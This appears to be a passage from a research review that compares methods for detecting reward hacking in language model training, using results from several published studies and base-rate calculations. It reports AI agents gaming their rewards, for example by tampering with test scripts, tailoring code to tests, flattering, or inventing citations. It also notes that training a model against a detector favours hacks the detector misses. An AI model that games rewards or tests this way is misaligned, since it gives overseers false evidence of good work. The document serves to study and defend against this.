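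A targeted edit tests only for an exploit the developer already suspects, so a stable score does not rule out others. A response that keeps its score after a developer removes its bullet points has probably not exploited formatting, but it may still contain an invented citation. Developers also cannot write targeted edits for exploits that nobody has thought of yet.

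## Detectors tested against labelled cases of reward hacking

Disagreement between reward models could serve as a general warning sign because, unlike a targeted edit, it does not require researchers to suspect a particular exploit first. To measure how well it detects hacking, they need responses labeled as hacked or sound without using that disagreement.

### Ensemble variance and reward model error

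The first results, reported in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), were discouraging. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, but members differed in the initial weights of the final layer and in which random half of the comparisons they were trained on. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that a person would prefer the first of two summaries.

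Gleave and Irving used this variance to choose which comparisons people should label next. After 4,096 labels, reward models trained on the pairs with the most disagreement were not significantly more accurate than those trained on random pairs. If disagreement marks a reward model's mistakes, labels for those pairs should improve it the most.

That failure could have had other causes, so they also measured the error directly. They used a reward model trained on the full dataset in place of the human labelers, so the correct probability for every pair was known. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement about a pair and its error on that pair was about 0.25 with three reward models and at most 0.36, a level reached with 42.

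A correlation of 0.36 makes a weak test. If disagreement and error, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution, flagging the half of the pairs with the most disagreement would catch about 76% of the tenth with the largest errors, along with 47% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, close to the 1.5 for disagreement among Kohli's nine judges.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles worked better when their members' pretraining differed, which supports that explanation. The pairs were also ordinary summaries that nobody had optimized against the reward models, so the correlation may be different for winners that exploit reward model errors.

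### Eight detectors on the same responses

Akter and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of detectors on optimized responses. They trained Llama 3 models against a fixed AI judge on four tasks and sampled responses at ten points during training. Three people then labeled 1,200 response pairs, and about 17% of the cases counted as hacked.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. F1 depends on the base rate, so the last column of the table gives each result's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the odds of hacking among flagged cases, precision/(1 − precision), divided by the odds among all cases, 0.171/0.829.

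| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 52.1% | 54.8% | 0.534 | 5.3 |
| Formatting features | 55.8% | 57.2% | 0.565 | 6.1 |
| Variance of scores when the judge's prompt changes | 66% | 64% | 0.65 | 9.4 |
| Disagreement between different judges | 67% | 66% | 0.66 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 67.3% | 70.2% | 0.687 | 10.0 |
| Correlation tracking | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 | 10.3 |
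| Judge with a prompt hardened against hacking | 71.3% | 68.7% | 0.700 | 12.0 |
| Full framework | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 | 12.3 |

The full framework, which combines the Evaluator Stress Test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning, performs modestly better than ensemble disagreement. With about 205 hacked cases, it would catch 154 of them and raise 61 false alarms, while disagreement would catch 144 and raise 70. The share of hacked cases caught has a standard error of about 3 percentage points for each method.

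The likelihood ratio of 10 for disagreement is far higher than the 1.6 above, possibly because training had optimized these responses against one judge. Some responses may exploit formatting preferences that other judges do not share, and swapping the judge should expose such errors. Hacking was more common with GPT-4 as the judge than with Llama 3 on every task, so the two judges apparently had different weaknesses.

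The result needs confirmation, partly because the paper is inconsistent. The 0.687 result appears as reward model ensemble disagreement in one table and as judge ensembling in another, so it is unclear what varied within the ensemble. The main table's "overall" row (74.2% precision, 78.6% recall) repeats the best of its eight individual rows. Those eight rows average 72.0% precision and 75.6% recall, close to the full framework's figures above.

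The values 0.534 and 0.734 also each appear twice, once as F1 and once as AUROC. Two detectors are unlikely to each have the same F1 and AUROC to three decimals, so one of the tables is probably wrong. AUROC is the probability that a random hacked case gets a higher suspicion score than a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance. If 0.534 is really the AUROC for length, length is nearly useless as a detector.

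Correlation tracking measures how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings during training, so it needs those ratings. The correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the ten checkpoints with GPT-4 as the judge. Correlation tracking caught 67 to 71% of the confident false claims, flattery and invented citations that the stress test mostly missed. It could do so because human ratings provide information that scores alone cannot, given the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved. However, a correlation describes a batch of responses, so it can show that hacking is under way but not which response to reject. Ensemble disagreement needs human labels only to set its threshold, and it came within 0.007 of correlation tracking.

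### The base rate

A detector that works well on a labeled dataset can still produce mostly false alarms in use. The headline recall in Akter and colleagues is 78.6%, and the false positive rate at the same setting is 6.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 13. For 10,000 responses:

| Share hacked | Hacked responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Precision | Share hacked among unflagged responses |
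|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1,336 | 515 | 72% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% | 0.2% |

At a base rate of 1%, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be correct. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.8%. Stricter checks on whether the edits preserved meaning reduced the false positive rate to 3.1% and recall to 71.3%. The likelihood ratio rose to 23, but precision at a 1% base rate is still only 19%.

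A flag with 11% precision can still be useful if the next step takes little effort, such as a human review. Automatically discarding every flagged response would be harder to justify, since it would remove about eight sound responses for every hacked one. Any detector can also lose accuracy once a model is trained against it, because training then favors hacks that the detector misses.

### Detectors that read the response

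A language model can also look for reward hacking by reading the task and the response, without any resampling. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models this way on 5,021 labeled cases from six public datasets. Each model estimated the probability that a response involved reward hacking, and a case counted as flagged if the estimate was 50% or more.

Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best AUROC, 0.962. False positive rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. These two models had overall accuracies of 93.4% and 75.3%, which imply likelihood ratios of about 40 and 2.4 if half of the cases were hacked. If only 1% of cases were hacked, their precision would be 29% and 2.4%.

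Long transcripts of agents using tools were harder to classify. On the two datasets of such transcripts, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that these two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, length and labeling, so tool use itself may not be the cause.

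In *EvilGenie*, language model judges were also more useful than withheld tests. The benchmark gave three commercial coding agents 145 problems with clear specifications. The withheld tests flagged nine programs that had passed all the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Human review found that two of these were hacks, three were partial solutions tailored to the tests, and four were honest attempts. This method missed three other hacks. Two had also failed the visible tests, and in the third, the agent had tampered with the test script although its solution was correct.

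On the same kind of problem, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors when judging programs from two of the agents, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program as a hack. But *EvilGenie* had only 12 confirmed hacks from those agents, including those on ambiguous problems. Even a judge that caught all 12 could have a true recall as low as 78%, the one-sided 95% confidence bound. The reviewers also concentrated on programs that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would probably be labelled as sound.

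Other detectors use the language model's internal activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained such a monitor before the model had learned to hack. A separate language model wrote examples of honest and hacked solutions, and the monitor was trained to distinguish them by the activations they produced in the original model. After reinforcement learning had made hacking common, the monitor, without retraining, flagged every response labeled as hacked, plus 14 others, out of 553. Ten of those 14 contained passages that a language model judge had marked as related to hacking.

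These detectors have information that a perturbation test lacks. The judges read the task's requirements, and the activation monitor was trained on examples of the expected exploits. Their results therefore don't show how well instability would do on the same cases, but they set a standard for it to meet. A developer who can get a likelihood ratio of 40 from a small language model has little reason to act on a signal with a ratio of 1.6.

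### Errors that recur on every run

Some scoring errors are completely stable, since a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors by training small coding models on 250 programming tasks. The reward came from about three tests per task, and a second set averaged 105 tests per task.

Switching to the larger set of tests can expose such a program, but a changed verdict did not always mean the program was wrong. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. An audit of all of them confirmed that 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36 to 61%. In two other model families, the figures were 45% and 63%. Some of the remaining failures were artifacts of the tests.

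Switching tests worked better for finding unreliable tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and counted how many passed only the original tests. That count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often the task later rewarded such programs. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of these outputs did not grow during training. The optimizer apparently selected existing errors rather than learning new ones.

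Researchers can also plant an error, which leaves little doubt about what the scorer got wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this in an environment called CHERRL (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One language model judge gives each response an ordinary score, and a second adds 0.5 whenever the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the total score led to hacking in six of eight settings.

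The researchers recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they could tell when hacking began. It started between step 68 and step 478, and earlier for features that already tended to occur in good answers. At the start of training, the odds ratio between using the feature and completing the task was 0.91 to 1.09 for the three earliest cases, and 0.53 and 0.57 for the two latest. A feature that is common in good answers is also harder to recognize as an exploit from a single response.

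Detectors then had to find the onset of hacking from training logs that showed only the total score. Monitors that judged the responses from each step in isolation detected hacking in three of the six runs, whether or not they could see the score. An agent that compared early responses with late ones detected it in all six, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents also detected it in all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison could not measure false positive rates.

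Redrawing the candidates would not remove the planted bonus. Replacing the biased total with the ordinary score would reveal the problem, but a developer with a real reward model has no unbiased version of it.

### Instability and choices within a prompt

A detector that looks accurate overall may not identify which of several responses to the same prompt is bad. Landesberg found this in GPT-5's scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores' correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

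The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better responses than others, and GPT-5's scores partly reflect this. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation splits into two parts:

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × (correlation between prompts) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × (correlation within prompts).

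The second part contributes only 0.06 (0.22 × 0.27) of the 0.47. Best-of-n depends entirely on that part, because all of its candidates answer the same prompt. Including an easy case can also inflate the overall correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, it rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four responses.

The same thing can happen with disagreement. If reward models disagree more on hard prompts, and hard prompts have more bad winners, disagreement will correlate with bad winners overall but may not help in choosing between two candidates for the same prompt. A fair test has to compare hacked and sound responses to the same prompts, or at least similar ones.

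The closest existing test of resampling as a warning sign is the one in which Landesberg found that disagreement between repeated scores modestly predicted the benefit of consulting a better judge. GPT-5 scored every response to 500 prompts five times. The benefit is the product of two things:

expected benefit = P(wrong choice) × average loss when the choice is wrong.

The prompts were sorted into five groups by the spread of their repeated scores. Across the groups, this spread had a correlation of 0.98 with the average loss and −0.22 with the share of wrong choices. Unstable scores therefore identified prompts where mistakes caused larger losses, not prompts where mistakes were more common. With only five groups, a correlation of −0.22 is too weak to suggest that wrong choices are less common when scores are unstable, but it is a reason to doubt that an unstable score means a wrong choice,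 at least with four candidates and little optimization.

Choosing candidates by the average of their repeated scores raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of that gain remained when GPT-5 rescored only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, which took 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20. So resampling can improve selection a little by reducing noise, even if it does not diagnose hacking.

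*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, links hacking to how often the leading result changed during a run. Agents provisionally kept results that improved the visible score. Among otherwise comparable runs, hacked runs tended to keep more results, and the number kept distinguished them from the others with an AUROC of 0.759 (95% interval 0.672 to 0.836). But the leader changed because the agent kept searching for higher scores, and a longer search also gives the agent more chances to find a shortcut. The count does not measure whether the final winner would be chosen again if the selection were repeated.

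No published study appears to have compared a winner's selection frequency directly with labels of reward hacking, so the likelihood ratio for resampling stability remains unmeasured. CHERRL would be suitable for measuring it. A researcher could take the winners from several stages of training, score the same candidates with judges trained in different ways, and count how often hacked and sound winners keep first place.

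Such a study would need a fair number of hacked cases. If a share a of the hacked winners and a share b of the sound ones give a certain result, the standard error of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about

√[(1 − a)/(a × number hacked) + (1 − b)/(b × number sound)].

In the hypothetical test from the first section, 80% of hacked winners and 40% of sound ones were unstable. With 12 hacked winners and 296 sound ones, the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio of an unstable result would run from 1.5 to 2.7. For a stable result it would run from 0.11 to 1.04, so a stable result could be strong evidence against hacking or no evidence at all. With 100 hacked winners and 900 sound ones, the interval for a stable result would narrow to between 0.22 and 0.50.
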